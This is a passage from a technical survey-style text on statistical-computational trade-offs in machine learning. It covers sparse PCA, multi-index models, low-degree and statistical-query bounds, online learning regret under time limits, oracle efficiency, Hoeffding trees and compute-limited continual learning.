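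Suppose 1,000 people belong to two camps, and the signal is a table with an entry for every pair, 1 if the two are in the same camp and −1 if they are not. The table has p = 10⁶ entries. Chandrasekaran and Jordan compare three convex sets. Every known method for the tightest set takes more than polynomial time. The next set takes on the order of p^(7/4) operations, or 3 × 10¹⁰, and the loosest takes p^(3/2), or 10⁹. All three need on the order of √p measurements, here about a thousand, so the numbers of measurements differ only by constant factors. The loosest set therefore takes about a million operations per measurement, about as many as it takes to read the table once.

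In this example, more computation per measurement reduces the number of measurements needed by a constant factor. In another example, a simplified form of sparse principal component analysis, the faster method needs on the order of p^(1/2) measurements and the slower one p^(1/4) · log p, so the reduction grows with the problem size p.

### Searching for a sparse pattern

Principal component analysis looks for the direction along which data vary most. In the sparse version, that direction involves only k of the d features. In *Computational Complexity of Statistics*, a survey of apparent limits on fast statistical methods, Wein (2025) models data with variance 1 + β along this hidden direction and variance 1 along every perpendicular direction.

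Ding, Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira developed a family of methods for this problem. The learner checks every pattern of ℓ features, with a plus or minus sign for each, and keeps the one along which the data vary most. A correct pattern has an excess variance of βℓ/k. With m examples, the largest accidental excess among about d^ℓ patterns is on the order of √(ℓ log d / m). The correct pattern stands out when its excess is the larger of the two, which requires

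m ≈ k² log d / (β²ℓ).

The table shows the result for d = 10,000, k = 100 and β = 1. It leaves out the logarithm and constant factors, so only the pattern of the numbers is meaningful.

| Features per pattern (ℓ) | Examples | Patterns to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 5,000 | 10⁸ |
| 4 | 2,500 | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 100 | 10²⁷² |

Doubling the parameter ℓ halves the number of examples needed and roughly squares the running time. Running time can thus be traded smoothly for examples, but it soon becomes impractically long.

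If the hidden direction involves 1,000 features instead of 100, the running time jumps when the number of examples falls below about d/β², here 10,000. Above that threshold, a fast method works for any k by computing the direction along which the data vary most, without using sparsity. With slightly fewer examples this method fails, and the learner has to search patterns of about 100 features, of which there are 10²⁷². Near such a threshold, a few more examples help more than any realistic amount of extra computation. As the number of examples falls further, the running time rises smoothly again. Wein points out that in community detection, where the task is to find groups in a random network, the running time seems to jump from polynomial to fully exponential at a similar threshold.

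### One target with two best methods

In a multi-index model, the label depends on the input only through a few hidden directions, rather than one as in a single-index model. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz, 2026) found that the method that needs the fewest examples to learn such a target is not always the fastest.

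The learner chooses a degree ℓ and expands each input into a table of products of ℓ coordinates. It then adds up the tables, using weights that depend on the labels, and extracts the strongest directions from the total. For even ℓ, it needs on the order of d^(ℓ/2)/s examples and d^ℓ · log d / s operations, where s is the strength of the target's signal at degree ℓ.

In one example, with probability one half, the label is the parity of eight hidden directions (the sign of the product of the input's components along them). Otherwise it depends on a single direction with generative exponent 12, which a fast learner needs on the order of d⁶ examples to find. The parity gives a strong signal at degree 8 and none at lower degrees. The single direction gives a signal at degree 2, but its strength there is only d⁻⁵.

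| Degree | Examples | Time | Computation per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | d⁴ | d⁸ log d | d⁴ log d |
| 2 | d⁶ | d⁷ log d | d log d |

With d = 100, and ignoring logarithms, the learner can use 10⁸ examples and 10¹⁶ operations, or 10¹² examples and 10¹⁴ operations. That is 10⁸ operations per example in the first case and 100 in the second, about as many as it takes to read the input.

Unlike in sparse principal component analysis, an intermediate number of examples doesn't shorten the running time. By the same formulas, degrees 4 and 6 need d⁶ examples, as many as degree 2, and take longer. A learner with d⁵ examples has too few for degree 2, so it must use degree 8, which requires fewer than d⁵, and its running time stays at d⁸ log d.

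These counts cover only the first step, in which the learner finds some of the hidden directions. Finding all nine means solving both halves of the mixture, which according to the formulas takes d⁶ examples and about d⁸ operations whichever half the learner solves first. In a different mixture in the paper, the trade-off remains even when the learner has to find every direction. This mixture combines a parity of eight directions with a parity of four that supplies only a fraction d^(−3/2) of the labels, and the two parities share two directions. Finding either parity makes the other easier to find. Finding both takes d⁴ examples and d⁸ log d operations if the learner starts with the larger parity, and d⁵ examples and d⁷ log d operations if it starts with the smaller.

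The running times and example counts of these methods are proven. The claim that no learner can achieve both the smaller number of examples and the shorter running time is a conjecture based on lower bounds for two restricted kinds of algorithm.

### Learning from averages alone

Statistical-query algorithms, which Michael Kearns introduced in 1993, learn from approximate statistics of the data rather than from individual examples. For instance, an algorithm can request the probability that the first two bits are equal and the label is 1, and it receives an answer accurate to within a tolerance τ. With real data, averaging over about 1/τ² examples would give such an answer. Many learning methods, including gradient descent, can work from averages like these, and such methods tolerate random label errors because the errors shift an average in a predictable way.

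Theorists can prove lower bounds for this kind of algorithm without relying on unproven assumptions. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated, and a query that helps detect one gives almost no information about most of the others. Blum and colleagues quote a theorem that if a class contains D nearly uncorrelated functions, either the number of queries or 1/τ must be at least ½ · D^(1/3). For parities on 100 bits, D is 2¹⁰⁰ and the bound is about 5 billion.

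The bound applies even if every label is correct. Gaussian elimination easily beats it in that case by using exact relations between individual examples, which are lost in an average. Elimination breaks down when some labels are wrong, but Blum and colleagues showed that a fast method can still beat the bound. If the relevant positions all lie among the first log n · log log n bits, their algorithm runs in polynomial time, whereas no statistical-query algorithm can learn the class with polynomially many queries of reasonable tolerance. They also proved that if ordinary queries cannot help a learner do better than guessing, neither can queries about groups of up to order log n examples at a time.

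### Polynomials of low degree

The other restricted class consists of polynomials in the data. For example, a learner could test whether a network contains a hidden cluster by counting the network's connections (a polynomial of degree 1) or its triangles (degree 3). The polynomial succeeds if its averages with and without a hidden cluster differ by much more than it typically fluctuates.

In this approach, the polynomial's degree stands in for running time. Roughly, degree log n corresponds to polynomial time, and a higher degree D to a time of about e^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The logarithm arises partly because many fast methods look for an unusually large eigenvalue of a matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches some direction. Suppose a 10,000-by-10,000 matrix of pure noise has eigenvalues between −1 and 1, and a hidden signal adds one of 1.1.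 In the 100th power of the matrix, the signal contributes 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000, to the sum of the eigenvalues, and the noise contributes at most 10,000. The power required grows only with the logarithm of the matrix size, so a polynomial of logarithmic degree can detect the signal.

For sparse principal component analysis with fewer examples than the cliff requires, no polynomial of degree far below k²/d succeeds in this sense. The best known methods take about e^(k²/d) time, up to logarithmic factors, as the degree predicts. Wein lists dozens of other problems where the predictions agree with the best known algorithms. He also notes that nobody has written down a proof that polynomials of degree k²/d succeed in the slow regime, so half of the evidence is missing there.

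Low-degree bounds are too coarse to distinguish a running time of d⁷ operations from one of d⁸. Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz therefore use them only to estimate the smallest number of examples, and estimate the shortest running time from the number of statistical queries. Both measures of difficulty apply to actual algorithms only by analogy.

### Where the low-degree prediction fails

Some fast algorithms need far fewer examples than low-degree polynomials do. For example, a learner might be given equations that each state the sum of three of 10,000 unknown bits, and have to tell whether one assignment satisfies all the equations or the right-hand sides are random. Low-degree polynomials need on the order of 10,000^1.5, or a million, equations, while Gaussian elimination needs a little over 10,000. If a constant fraction of the equations is wrong, Gaussian elimination fails, and no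 known fast method does better than low-degree polynomials.

With such cases in mind, Samuel Hopkins proposed in 2018 that the low-degree prediction is right under three conditions. When the data has no hidden structure, its entries must be independent. The hidden structure must look the same however one relabels the underlying items, such as the people in a network. The algorithm must also still work when random values replace a constant fraction of the entries.

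Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) disproved the conjecture in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* by constructing data that meet all three conditions and hide a secret polynomial behind noise and shuffled labels. No polynomial test of degree up to nearly n gains any advantage, which would suggest that detection takes nearly exponential time. Yet a decoding method for error-correcting codes detects the structure in time n^O(log n). That is more than polynomial, so the result does not refute the version of the conjecture that concerns only polynomial-time algorithms.

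*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then refuted that version too. It constructs random networks with n members in which any small set of connections looks exactly like coin flips, where "small" can mean any chosen power of log n. To distinguish these networks from truly random ones, the test takes a table of the connections between a few members and about √n others, and adds rows that are products of existing rows. In a truly random network, the columns of the enlarged table are almost certainly independent, meaning that no group of them adds up to zero. In the constructed networks, the products all come from a small family of polynomials, so there are too few different ones to keep the columns independent. The test still works with a low constant rate of noise, because enough columns are untouched, and it takes no longer than reading the network.

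*Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) describes a problem closer to noisy parity, a system of noisy equations that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve although the low-degree method predicts exponential difficulty. But the designer chooses which unknowns appear together in each equation, so the result does not give a faster algorithm to a learner that receives random strings.

All three constructions hide algebraic structure like that in error-correcting codes. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude such structure whenever a fast algorithm can still detect it through noise, but how to state that condition is an open problem. Buhai and colleagues still accept the failure of low-degree polynomials as evidence of hardness, which seems fair for sparse principal component analysis, where no comparable hidden structure has turned up. A designer who relies on such a bound should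 still check the data for exact algebraic patterns, since these may allow a fast method even when every low-degree test fails.

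## How much does a time limit on each round cost an online learner?

An online learner makes a prediction for each input as it arrives, then sees the correct answer and updates its rule. Each cycle is a round, and T is the number of rounds. If the learner has a fixed time for each round, that time is its computation per example.

### Regret

*Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) uses spam filtering as an example. The filter has a weight for every word. In each round it classifies one message and incurs a loss that depends on its error. Its regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed set of weights, chosen after seeing all the messages. If the filter makes 31,000 mistakes on a million messages and the best fixed weights make 30,000, the regret is 1,000, or 0.1% of the messages. As long as regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the average excess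 loss per round shrinks towards zero.

A PAC guarantee assumes that examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Regret compares two total losses on the same sequence of messages, with no reference to a distribution, so a regret guarantee can hold even if a spammer writes each message after studying how the filter treated the earlier ones. Hazan requires only bounded losses and a bounded set of allowed weights, since otherwise a single message could cause a loss so large that the filter would never recover. If the examples do meet the PAC assumption, a standard conversion turns an average regret of ε into an excess error of about ε.

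### First-order and second-order updates

Online gradient descent makes one SGD update per round, and its regret after T rounds is on the order of √T. For convex losses in general, no learner can guarantee a smaller order of regret, even with unlimited time per round.

Extra computation does help when the loss is curved enough. A loss f is exp-concave if exp(−αf) is concave for some α > 0. Squared error and the logistic loss qualify when inputs and weights are bounded, but the SVM loss does not, because it is made of straight pieces. For exp-concave losses, the online Newton step keeps a d-by-d table of how past gradients vary together and uses it to rescale each correction, much as the least-squares filter does. The orders of magnitude below omit constants and come from Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2025), *A Simple, Optimal and Efficient Algorithm for Online Exp-Concave Optimization*.

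| Method | Operations per round | Regret | T = 10⁶, d = 10 | T = 10⁶, d = 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online gradient descent | d | √T | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Online Newton step | d², plus projections | d log T | 140 | 28,000 |

With ten weights, the Newton step reaches an average regret of 0.001 after about 117,000 rounds, while gradient descent takes a million. Both use roughly 10⁷ operations in total, so the Newton step needs fewer examples but about the same amount of computation. Halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds with gradient descent, but only slightly more than twice as many with the Newton step.

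For the mail filter with 2,000 weights, the Newton step's guarantee is better only after about 1.8 billion messages, or three weeks at 1,000 messages per second. Both guarantees are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a learner limited to d operations per round must have regret of order √T on curved losses. Some methods compress the table and take time proportional to d, under extra assumptions.

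The Newton step also makes projection slower. When a step takes the weights outside the allowed set, the learner has to project them back to the nearest allowed point. If the set is a ball, gradient descent does this by shrinking all the weights by the same factor. The Newton step uses its table to measure distance, so finding the nearest point takes about d³ operations in practice, possibly in every round.

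Wang and colleagues let the weights move into a larger ball and do the slow projection only when the weights leave it. This happens in at most about √(T log T) rounds, or 3,700 in a million, and the regret stays on the order of d log T. An earlier method, from *Quasi-Newton Steps for Efficient Online Exp-Concave Optimization* (2022), also averages about d² + d³/√T time per round, but the constant in its regret bound is about 25 times larger.

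Both results limit the average time per round. With 2,000 weights, one projection takes 8 billion operations, or eight seconds on the machine from the mail example, during which 8,000 messages arrive. The saving therefore helps only a learner that can let messages wait and catch up later, not one that must finish every update before the next message.

### The proven price of fewer optimization calls

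For some sets of allowed choices, even an ordinary projection takes too long. A recommender system, for instance, may have to choose a large table of predicted ratings with a simple overall structure. Projecting onto the set of such tables requires a full singular value decomposition of a matrix. Minimizing a linear loss over the set requires only the matrix's leading pair of singular vectors, which takes much less work to compute. Online Frank-Wolfe does this minimization once per round and moves part of the way towards the result. Its regret is on the order of T^(3/4).

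Weibel, Koolen and colleagues (2026), in *An Ω(T^(3/4)) lower bound for projection-free online learning with linear minimization oracles*, proved that this is the real price of the restriction. Any learner that makes at most m such calls per round has a worst-case regret of at least order

T^(3/4) / m^(1/4).

An extended Frank-Wolfe method matches this up to a constant until m reaches T, where the regret is back to √T. Halving the regret takes 16 times as much computation per round. With a million rounds, the regret is about 32,000 with one call per round, 16,000 with 16 calls, and 1,000 with a million calls.

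The proof uses a hard case in which the corners of the allowed set form a chain, numbered from zero, and each call can reveal at most the next corner. The losses in round t reward only corners numbered mt or higher. By then the learner has found at most the first mt corners, so it never gets a reward, while the last corner in the chain gets one in every round. The geometry limits that reward to about 1/(mT)^(1/4) per round, and summing it over T rounds gives the bound.

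The bound holds only when the number of dimensions is much larger than T, because the chain needs that many dimensions. With fewer dimensions, a method that adds random noise to its calls can do better. It makes one call per round, and for linear losses in n dimensions its regret is on the order of n^(1/4)·√T, which is 10,000 when n = 10,000 and T is one million.

### Capping the number of stored examples

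A kernel method predicts by comparing each new input with stored examples and adding up their labels, weighted by similarity. It can learn rules that no linear filter can express, but it keeps storing examples, so each prediction takes longer than the last. *Fast Bounded Online Gradient Descent Algorithms for Scalable Kernel-Based Online Learning* (2012) calls this the method's main shortcoming. The usual remedy is to store at most B examples. According to the survey *Online Learning* (2018), a learner that exceeds this limit can delete an example, project its contribution onto the remaining ones, or merge two examples into one. Deleting is fastest but often gives poor results.

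The analysis in *Budget Online Multiple Kernel Learning* (2015) shows what a cap can cost. Its learner stores at most αT/β examples on average, where α and β are settings, and its regret includes the term ‖f‖·√(2βT/α), where ‖f‖ is the size of the rule f that it competes with. To stay within B examples, the designer sets β to αT/B, and the term becomes

‖f‖ · T · √(2/B).

If one comparison takes 2,000 operations, the mail filter's budget of a million operations per message allows B = 500. The extra regret is then at most 0.063T‖f‖, where T is the number of messages. Quadrupling B halves this limit. For any fixed B, the extra term grows in proportion to T, so the bound no longer guarantees that the average regret goes to zero. To keep the term at order √T, B must grow in proportion to T.

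Some loss is unavoidable in the worst case. *Ahpatron* (2023) notes that no useful mistake bound for a capped learner can hold against every rule f without further assumptions. But *Learnability in Online Kernel Selection with Memory Constraint via Data-dependent Regret Analysis* (2024) shows that when some kernel matches the data well, a cap of only order ln T is enough for regret to grow more slowly than T.

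Second-order updates also exist for kernels. *Improved Kernel Alignment Regret Bound for Online Kernel Learning* (2022) describes one that has a regret of about D ln²T for exp-concave losses and takes about D² ln⁴T operations, where D is the effective number of dimensions that the data occupy. In an easy case where D is about ln T, the regret at T = 10⁶ is about 2,600 and the update takes about 7 million operations. Since √T is only 1,000 at that point, the method improves on a √T guarantee only on longer streams.

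### Choosing among N experts

Suppose the learner chooses in each round among N experts, which may be people, programs or the rules in a finite class. Exponential weights keeps a weight for each expert, lowers it whenever that expert incurs a loss, and follows an expert at random with probability proportional to its weight. Its regret over T rounds is on the order of √(T ln N), which is about 4,700 for the 3.5 billion mail rules and a million messages. The regret depends on N only through its logarithm, but the learner has to update all N weights in every round, and the mail machine has time for only a million operations per round.

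*Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice* (Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer, 2013) shows that a learner that consults only M of the N experts per round can achieve a regret of order √((N/M)·T ln N). With M at a million, that is 59 times the earlier figure, or a regret of about 277,000 mistakes on a million messages. The learner needs N/M times as many rounds to reach the same average regret, so the total number of consultations stays the same. A tight memory limit increases the regret further. *Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model* (2026) proves a regret of about n·T^(2/3) for a learner that consults one of n experts per round and has very little memory.

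With independent examples, a learner that can quickly find the rule with the lowest error on past data doesn't need to go through the experts one by one. Theorists model this ability as an optimization oracle, which returns the best rule so far in a single step. By the bound for finite classes, about ln N examples are then enough for a fixed target error. Hazan and Koren (2015) proved in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* that online learning gains much less from the same oracle. Even with it, any online learner needs total time on the order of √N to guarantee a small average regret, compared with N without it. For mail rules on 100 features, √N is about 7 × 10²³.

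They also gave a learner that matches this bound, taking roughly constant time per round with an average regret of about N^(1/4)/√T. With N = 3.5 billion and a target average regret of 0.1, it needs about 6 million rounds and as many steps, if an oracle call counts as one step. Exponential weights needs only 2,200 rounds but about 8 × 10¹² operations. The learner with the oracle therefore does about a millionth of the computation but needs 2,700 times as many examples.

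The oracle helps less here because the best rule on past rounds may do badly on the next one. Suppose the only rules are "everything is spam" and "nothing is spam", and an opponent labels each message so that the rule with the fewest past errors gets it wrong. A learner that always uses that rule errs on every message, while the better of the two rules errs on at most half.

### When an oracle is enough

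A well-known remedy is to add random noise to each rule's record before choosing the leader, so that the opponent cannot predict the choice. Independent noise for N rules takes N random numbers, but Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues showed in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* (2016) that a few shared random numbers are enough for some classes. The learner adds a small set of made-up examples to the real history, with random weights, and calls the oracle once per round. If there are k examples such that any two rules differ on at least one of them, the regret is on the order of k√T for right-or-wrong losses.

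Mail rules that can require features but not forbid them are such a class. With 20 features, there are 20 messages that each lack exactly one. A rule rejects such a message exactly when it requires the missing feature, so these 20 messages are enough to distinguish all of the roughly one million rules. If rules may also forbid features, some of them accept just one message each, and separating those takes about a million messages, which makes the bound useless. Dudík and colleagues used the method for sellers who choose reserve prices in repeated auctions.

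An oracle can also be enough when the opponent has less control over the inputs. Buzaglo and Hazan (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient Online Classification with Stochastic Inputs and Adversarial Outputs*, assume that inputs are drawn independently from an unknown distribution while an opponent chooses the losses. Their learner attaches random noise to each past input and makes one oracle call per round. Its regret is √(T ln N) times log²T, so the time limit does not change the rate apart from the logarithmic factor. That factor is about 190 at a million rounds, so the guarantee is weak for streams of that length.

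Voitovych, Block and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning*, allow inputs that depend on the past, as long as no input is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under some fixed distribution. One noisy oracle call per round gives a regret of about d√(T/σ), where d is the VC dimension. The learner doesn't need to know σ or the distribution, and the bound is within a factor of about √d of the best possible.

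All of these results count each oracle call as a single step, but a call may take a long time, because finding the rule that best fits noisy labels is often computationally hard.

An online learner can also make far more mistakes if it knows the class of rules only through the oracle. Let L be the number of mistakes that the best online learner makes in the worst case when it knows the class and some rule in it is perfect. Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2025), in *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls*, proved that a learner with only oracle access makes on the order of 2^L mistakes or more in the worst case, however many calls it makes. For L = 10, that is about a thousand mistakes instead of ten.

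Regret also depends on the number of calls. According to *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2026), a learner that makes Q calls over T rounds, with Q well below √T, has regret of at least order T/Q. With 100 calls in a million rounds, this is about 10,000. The paper's algorithm needs far more calls than the lower bound requires. For a class with VC dimension 1, it needs about a thousand calls per round to guarantee regret of order T^(3/4), or about 32,000 at a million rounds. How many of these calls are necessary is an open question.

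### Data from a process with limited time

Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *Learning with Simulators*, put the time limit on the process that generates the inputs instead of on the learner. The inputs may depend on one another, as successive weather readings do, in any way that a polynomial-time program could generate. The labels must follow a fixed rule from a class of VC dimension d.

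A single learner then works for every such process without knowing which one it faces. It draws artificial input sequences from a universal sampler, which gives some probability to the output of every short program, and lists all the ways rules in the class can label them. It trains a predictor for each labelling, then runs exponential weights with these predictors as experts. With an optimization oracle, its running time is polynomial in T^d and in the running time of the process, so it is practical only for small d.

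Its regret is at most on the order of

d log T + d·K²·2^K,

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the inputs within the time limit. For K = 20, the second term is about 400 million times d, so the guarantee is of no use until the stream is longer than that. A learner with time exponential in T can replace this term with d·K, or 20d.

A learner that can only draw complete artificial sequences also needs running time exponential in d. The paper proves that with too few draws and oracle calls, its regret on some classes is proportional to T. If the simulator can instead continue the sequence from the inputs seen so far, a learner with polynomial running time can achieve regret on the order of √(dT(1 + D)), where D measures how far the simulator is from the true process. Such simulators exist for some physical systems, including those whose state changes linearly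 with random disturbances.

### When no polynomial time per round is enough

In the SAT class of *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, a time limit per round causes extra mistakes, but their number eventually stops growing. On other tasks, the regret keeps growing with T. In *Bandits with Single-Peaked Preferences and Limited Resources* (2025), a learner repeatedly assigns users to options under a budget, and an option costs the same however many users share it. Unless P = NP, every learner that takes polynomial time per round has worst-case regret proportional to T.

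To prove this, the paper fixes every user's reward for every option and runs the learner on the same rewards in each round. If the learner's regret grew more slowly than T, its average reward would eventually come within 10% of the best possible, so at least one of its assignments would be at least 90% as good as the best. But guaranteeing an assignment more than about 63% as good as the best is NP-hard, even with all the rewards known in advance. Neither a larger polynomial time limit per round nor more rounds would help such a learner.

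## What should a learner do when data arrive faster than it can process them?

A learner that cannot keep up with its data stream has to skip some examples. How much this hurts learning depends mainly on whether the process generating the data changes over time.

### Skipping examples on a steady stream

Suppose the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and the learner keeps each with probability η, its data throughput. After n arrivals it has learned from about ηn independent draws from the same distribution, so any guarantee for n examples holds with ηn in place of n. If the excess error after n examples is a/√n, where a depends on the class of rules and the method, skipping raises it to a/√(ηn). With η = 25%, the least-squares mail filter needs four days of traffic to learn what it could have learned in one if it processed every message. Skipping delays learning by a constant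 factor, but the filter can still reach any positive excess error with enough traffic.

The same formula shows when a method that needs more computation per example is worth the skipped examples. If the machine is already running at full capacity, a method that does k times as much work on each example can use only 1/k as many. It is better only if it needs fewer than 1/k as many examples to reach the same error.

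The choice of examples to skip matters too. If a filter learns from every fourth message, a spammer who knows the schedule can send only messages that the filter skips. *Learning from Snapshots of Discrete and Continuous Data Streams* (Devulapalli and Hanneke, 2024) analyses a learner that must label a continuous stream but sees the correct answer only at moments it chooses. An opponent fixes the stream in advance, and some rule in the class always labels it correctly. If the learner's schedule is predictable, the opponent can show the same input at every scheduled moment and difficult inputs in between, so the learner's total time in error has no limit.

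Their remedy is to have the learner wait a random time, up to w, before each new look at the stream. The learner is then wrong for an expected total time of at most w·L, where L is the number of mistakes that the best online learner makes in the worst case when it sees every answer. With L = 10 and a window of eight seconds, the learner looks about once every four seconds and is wrong for at most 80 seconds on average, however long the stream runs.

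Real systems often drop examples only when a queue overflows, so most of the losses fall in busy periods. If spam comes in bursts, a spam filter then trains on too little of it. The learner can avoid this bias by dropping examples at random, recording the probability of keeping each one when it arrives, and weighting each example it keeps by one over that probability. Arockiaraj and colleagues choose their training images by reservoir sampling. The learner stores the first m images of each stretch of the stream, then keeps the n-th image with probability m/n, replacing a randomly chosen stored one. At the end of the stretch, every image is equally likely to be in storage.

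### When the target moves

Under drift, old examples become misleading, so a learner cannot make up for skipped examples by waiting. A simple model shows how much it loses. Let v be the drift per arrival, meaning the error that an unchanged rule gains with each new arrival. Suppose the learner uses only its m most recent examples. Since it skips some arrivals, those m examples stretch back over m/η of them. Its error is then roughly

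a/√m + vm/η.

The first term falls as m grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative to zero gives m = (aη/2v)^(2/3), and the error at that point is

1.89 · (a²v/η)^(1/3).

For the mail stream of 1,000 messages per second, let a = 1 and v = 10⁻⁹. If the filter were left unchanged for a day, its error would rise by about 9 percentage points.

| Throughput η | Best number of recent examples | Time they span | Lowest excess error |
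|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 250,000 | 17 minutes | 0.30% |
| 50% | 397,000 | 13 minutes | 0.24% |
| 100% | 630,000 | 10 minutes | 0.19% |

Doubling the throughput lowers the floor on excess error by about a fifth, and halving the floor takes eight times the throughput. Waiting doesn't help, because after 17 minutes even the slowest of these learners has all the examples it can use. An excess error of 0.2% requires a throughput of at least 84%, so a learner at 50% will never reach it. On a steady stream, that learner would only have needed twice as long as one that processes every example.

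Storing the excess messages in a queue increases error, because the drift continues while they wait. If a million messages are waiting and the filter processes 250 per second, each new message waits over an hour. Four million more arrive in that time, and the drift adds 0.4 percentage points of error, more than the 0.30% floor. On a drifting stream, an overloaded learner should drop the oldest waiting examples first.

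The cube root also appears in the theory of drifting distributions. In the 1990s Rakesh Barve and Philip Long studied a class of VC dimension d whose best rule may be imperfect, with a distribution that changes by at most Δ between consecutive examples. They showed that the lowest excess error a learner can guarantee is on the order of (dΔ)^(1/3), up to a logarithmic factor. This matches the model if d is replaced by a² and Δ by v/η, since the distribution can change four times as much between the examples a learner uses if it uses only one arrival in four.

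If at every moment some rule in the class is perfect, the learner needs fewer examples to find it, and the lowest achievable error is about √(dΔ). Doubling the throughput then lowers this error by 29%. David Helmbold and Long studied this case in 1994 and also considered running time. Their polynomial-time tracker for general classes tolerates only about 1/d of the drift rate that their tracker with unlimited time tolerates, even if the learner skips no examples.

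### Hoeffding trees

Another response to a fast stream is to design a learner that does very little work on each example. Domingos and Hulten did this for decision trees in *Mining High-Speed Data Streams* (2000). A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as "does the message contain 'prize'?", until the input reaches a leaf, which holds a label. Ordinary tree learners go through all the stored examples to choose each test. Domingos and Hulten observed that a small number of examples is usually enough to choose one test, so the learner can use new examples from the stream to choose the next one.

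Their learner, called a Hoeffding tree, works as follows:

1. It starts with a single leaf, which keeps a count for every combination of feature, value and label.
2. It passes each new example down the tree to a leaf and adds one to the counts that match it. With 100 features, this takes 100 additions. The learner then discards the example.
3. From time to time it uses a leaf's counts to estimate each feature's information gain, which is how much a test on that feature would reduce the uncertainty about the label.
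4. If the best feature leads the second best by more than a certain margin, the leaf becomes a test on that feature, with a new leaf for each outcome. Later examples go on to the new leaves.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's bound on averages. If n independent observations lie in a range of width R, their average exceeds the true mean by more than

R · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

with probability at most δ. For two labels, information gain lies between 0 and 1 bit, so R = 1. With δ = 10⁻⁷ and a gap of 0.05 between the two best features, the leaf needs n = 16.1/(2 × 0.05²), or about 3,200 examples. Half the gap would take four times as many. A much looser δ of 10⁻³ would still take about 1,400, so the tree can afford to be nearly certain of each test.

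If two features are almost equally good, a leaf might never split. Domingos and Hulten therefore let it split on the current leader once the error margin falls below 0.05, which for δ = 10⁻⁷ also happens at about 3,200 examples. In one test, removing this rule lowered the tree's accuracy from 86.9% to 72.9% because the tree hardly grew.

They also proved that the tree ends up close to the one that unlimited data would produce. If an example that reaches any given level of the tree stops there with probability p, the two trees send an example along different paths with probability at most δ/p. For δ = 10⁻⁷ and p = 0.01%, that is at most one example in a thousand.

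The Hoeffding tree was compared on 14 artificial tasks with C4.5, a standard tree learner that keeps its examples in memory. Both had 40 MB, which limited C4.5 to 100,000 examples. C4.5 was better up to 25,000 examples because it reuses each one at several levels of the tree. With a longer stream, the Hoeffding tree reached 88.7% accuracy on average, against 76.5% for C4.5. It processed 20 million examples in 625 seconds, about 32,000 per second, while reading them from disk took 5,752 seconds. More computation per example helped little, since recalculating the gains after every example instead of every 200 took 3.8 times as long and added 1.1 percentage points of accuracy.

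The guarantee is weaker than it looks because Hoeffding's bound applies to averages of independent observations, and information gain is a more complicated function of the counts. *Learning from Data Streams* calls the method mathematically unjustified, partly for this reason, and criticises the trees for growing slowly and being hard to change afterwards. The original analysis also assumes that the distribution of the data stays the same, and a plain Hoeffding tree keeps its first test even if a different one becomes best. Later versions replace outdated branches, and practitioners usually run many trees together and discard the ones that do badly.

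Work per example also stays constant only while the tree stays the same size. *Towards Stream Learning on Embedded Systems* (Buschjäger, Gunasekara and Gomes, 2026) compared seven stream learners on 13 streams of 14,000 to 11 million examples. With no memory limit, Hoeffding trees grew by a median factor of 7.37 between the first tenth of a stream and its end, and took 1.42 times as long per example. With the same slowdown, a tree that at first used 80% of the time between arrivals would need 114% of it by the end and would have to skip examples.

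Tree ensembles that replace their weaker members grew by only about 5%, but all of them were too large from the start to fit into 128 KiB. Two compact methods, a tree that restructures itself and a small ensemble that prunes its members, stayed the same size and ranked best under the tightest memory limit. The large ensembles overtook them once the limit was above about 1 MB. Buschjäger and colleagues picked the best settings for each method in hindsight, so all of the methods would probably be somewhat less accurate in practice.

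### Continual learning with a limited budget

Neural networks that keep training on a changing stream tend to lose what they learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedies take extra computation. Replay mixes stored examples into each new batch, and distillation penalises the network for giving different answers from an earlier version of itself. Tests without a time limit could not show whether a remedy's benefit outweighed the harm from the examples a learner would miss while applying it.

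Ghunaim and colleagues compared learning methods on a stream of 39 million time-stamped photographs. The network has to predict which of 712 regions each photograph was taken in. At each step 128 new photographs arrive, and the network predicts their regions before learning from them. The stream is just slow enough for simple replay, which trains on the new photographs and 128 stored ones, to keep up. A method that needs k times as much computation trains on only one batch in k. The results below are for a store of 40,000 photographs.

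| Method | Computation, relative to simple replay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | 1 | 20.27% |
| ACE (changed loss function) | 1 | 19.42% |
| LwF (distillation) | 1.33 | 18.69% |
| RWalk (penalty on changing important weights) | 2 | 16.07% |
| MIR (selects which stored examples to replay) | 2.5 | 11.89% |
| PoLRS (trains three copies to set the step size) | 3 | 13.59% |
| GSS (selects a varied set of examples to store) | 6 | 9.10% |

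The more computation a method needs, the lower its accuracy, with few exceptions. Ghunaim and colleagues then gave simple replay extra training steps so that it missed as many batches as each rival. It was still more accurate, but its lead over the methods that need the most computation shrank to at most 3.5 points. Missed batches therefore explain much of the gap, but not all of it. On a stream slow enough for every method to keep up, simple replay with extra steps beat GSS by 17 points. For the rival methods, ordinary training would have been a better use of the extra computation.

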